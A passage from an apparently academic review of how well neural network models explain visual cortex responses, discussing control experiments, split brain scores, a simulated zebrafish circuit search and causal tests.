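The 2026 theory by Wang and colleagues explains this gap with a simple linear model. Let x be a list of image features, w the neuron's true weights and ŵ the fitted weights. The predicted response is the product ŵ·x. If the features are uncorrelated and feature i has variance σᵢ² across natural images, the mean squared error of the prediction is

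prediction error = Σᵢ σᵢ² · (ŵᵢ − wᵢ)²

A large error in a weight does little harm if its feature hardly varies. Control is different because it changes the image along ŵ itself. The smallest change in the features that raises the predicted response by 1 is ŵ/‖ŵ‖², and it raises the actual response by

actual effect = (w·ŵ)/‖ŵ‖²

The variances don't appear in this formula, so an error in a weak feature counts as much as an error in a strong one.

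Suppose a neuron responds to the outline of a face, which has a variance of 1, and ignores a fine texture with a variance of 0.0001. The true weights are (1, 0) and the fitted weights are (1, 5). On natural images, the predictions still have a correlation of 0.999 with the true responses. But the smallest image change that raises the predicted response by 1 changes the outline by 0.04 and the texture by 0.19. The texture change is 19 times its standard deviation, which makes the image unlike any natural one, and the neuron's response rises by only 0.04. Without noise, the responses would still correlate perfectly with the predictions, but the noise in a real recording would easily hide such a small effect.

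Errors of this size are plausible. With 1,000 images, a noise variance of 1 and no ridge penalty, the typical error is about 0.03 in the outline's weight and 3.2 in the texture's. A ridge penalty of 1 reduces the texture error to about 0.3. But an image has many fine textures, and with a hundred of them the actual effect would still be only about a ninth of the intended one. Researchers usually choose the penalty by how well the model predicts natural images, which gives them little reason to correct these errors.

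The theory also explains why some networks that fail to control a neuron can still predict which images from other networks will control it. In the example, the faulty model correctly predicts the response to any image in which only the outline has changed.

The same reasoning suggests that tiny changes to an image could greatly alter a model's predictions. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, found this in models fitted to human brain scans. Networks with nearly equal accuracy differed widely in how much imperceptible changes to the images altered their predictions. Changes designed for one standard network often had little effect on others. McNeal and Ratan Murty computed these effects in the models and note that the effect of such changes on the brain is unknown.

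Adversarially trained networks do well in most of these experiments, and Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also favour robust models in *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*. But adversarial training uses images optimized to mislead a network, and researchers make metamers, controversial stimuli and control images by similar optimization. Adversarially trained networks may therefore do well partly because they were trained on similar images. The neurons' responses are still evidence that the standard networks' predictions were wrong, but they don't show that the brain learns through anything like adversarial training.

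Control also can't show that a model has the right units. Fits to A and D in the four-photograph example give the same predictions, so both would produce the same altered images and control the target equally well.

### Splitting the score

Researchers can also learn more from existing recordings by splitting the score into parts. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling visual cortex by maximizing layer-wise multiscale manifold capacity*, did this in two ways for macaque V1, V2 and V4. The models they compared included simpler filter models of V1 and V2 and versions of AlexNet with different training, one of which had random weights.

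They first split the score by type of stimulus. The V1 and V2 recordings included responses to artificial textures and to noise with the same amount of detail at each scale. Models predicted V2 responses to textures better than responses to noise, but there was no such difference in V1. The V4 images included intact photographs and versions scrambled into textures within increasingly large windows. Accuracy fell sharply once the windows were wider than 1.6 degrees of visual angle. Most models showed these same patterns, so splitting the score revealed a shared weakness but did little to separate them.

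Limiting the number of units was more informative. For each neuron, Yerxa and colleagues selected between 5 and 1,000 model units with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, then fitted them by ridge regression. In V1, the random network came close to the label-trained network only when the fit could use hundreds of units. In V2, the models differed mainly in how much their few best units could predict, and adding units helped them all by similar amounts. A score based on thousands of units can therefore hide that one network has a few units resembling a neuron while another needs a large mixture.

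However, a sparse score has its own bias because it penalizes models like D, whose units mix variables that the target's neurons encode separately.

### A simulated fish with a known circuit

None of these experiments lets us check the winning model against the true mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* avoids this problem by using a simulated larval zebrafish whose circuit is completely known. The simulated fish swims in response to moving stripes, and the task was to forecast the activity of 36 neural units over 256 milliseconds, given their past activity, the visual input and whether the fish was swimming.

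In automated searches, a language model repeatedly rewrote the code of candidate models. The searches used three patterns of motion and kept a fourth for testing. One search had no information about the circuit. Another had its wiring diagram, but not the strengths of the connections or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. To measure how well a model had recovered the mechanism, the researchers calculated how a small change in each unit would affect every other unit, and compared the results with those for the true circuit. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

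| | Best model, no wiring | Best model, with wiring | Median of top 50, no wiring | Median of top 50, with wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error, familiar motion | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| Forecast error, new motion | 0.13995 | 0.00027 | 0.00833 | 0.00030 |
| Error in recovered connections | 8.33 | 0.26 | 7.58 | 0.34 |

Without the wiring diagram, selecting for forecast accuracy alone did not lead to the right circuit, and models with better forecasts did not necessarily have better mechanisms. The model that best forecast familiar motion was worse than the median of the top 50 models from the same search, both at forecasting new motion and at recovering the true connections. It relied on connections among a group of units that are not connected to each other in the true circuit. Regression similarly favoured a recurrent network when the target was a ResNet18. With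 the wiring diagram, both forecasts and mechanism improved.

The correct model can even score below a simple baseline. When the researchers ran the true circuit without its visual input, its forecasts were worse than those of a baseline that used only average past activity. The circuit's activity died away, while the baseline captured the activity that the input had sustained. Brain recordings usually miss some inputs to an area, so a correct model of the area could score poorly for the same reason.

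However, the conditions were unusually favourable because the simulation had no missing units, the recordings were almost perfect and the circuit was small. The search with the wiring diagram also used hints about how the circuit was organized and what its inputs did, so the improvement may not come from the diagram alone.

### Anatomical and causal tests

Different mechanisms can produce the same ordinary responses. Suppose neurons X and Z always fire together after neuron Y. Y might drive X, which drives Z, or Y might drive both directly. A recording of all three neurons under natural stimulation could look the same either way. Silencing X would distinguish the two cases, because Z would stop firing only in the first. A wiring diagram could also distinguish them by showing whether X connects to Z.

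Researchers have begun to use both kinds of evidence, and the zebrafish paper cites an example of each. Lappalainen and others (2024) used a wiring diagram to constrain models of the fruit fly's visual system. Sourmpis and others (2025) found that biologically informed models performed better than generic recurrent networks under optogenetic perturbations, in which light switches genetically modified neurons on or off. But a wiring diagram doesn't give the strength of every connection, and the most complete diagrams are of small animals such as flies, while most brain scores are for monkeys and people.

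*Recurrent network contributions to visual response dynamics in macaque IT* describes a causal test of a fitted model. The researchers fitted a network's adaptation settings, which determine how its activity changes over time, to each neuron's responses to images. They then stimulated a small region of IT with light for 200 milliseconds and injected a matching current into the network's units to see whether the same settings would reproduce the neurons' responses. A model that had learned only the usual time course of a visual response could fail this test.

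Such experiments are invasive, reach only part of an area, and usually affect many neurons at once. Researchers must also decide which units in a model correspond to the neurons they stimulate or silence. If they silence the target's size neuron, they can remove the matching unit from A, but D has no such unit. They would have to remove a mixture of D's two units, and they would need to fit a linear map to find which mixture.
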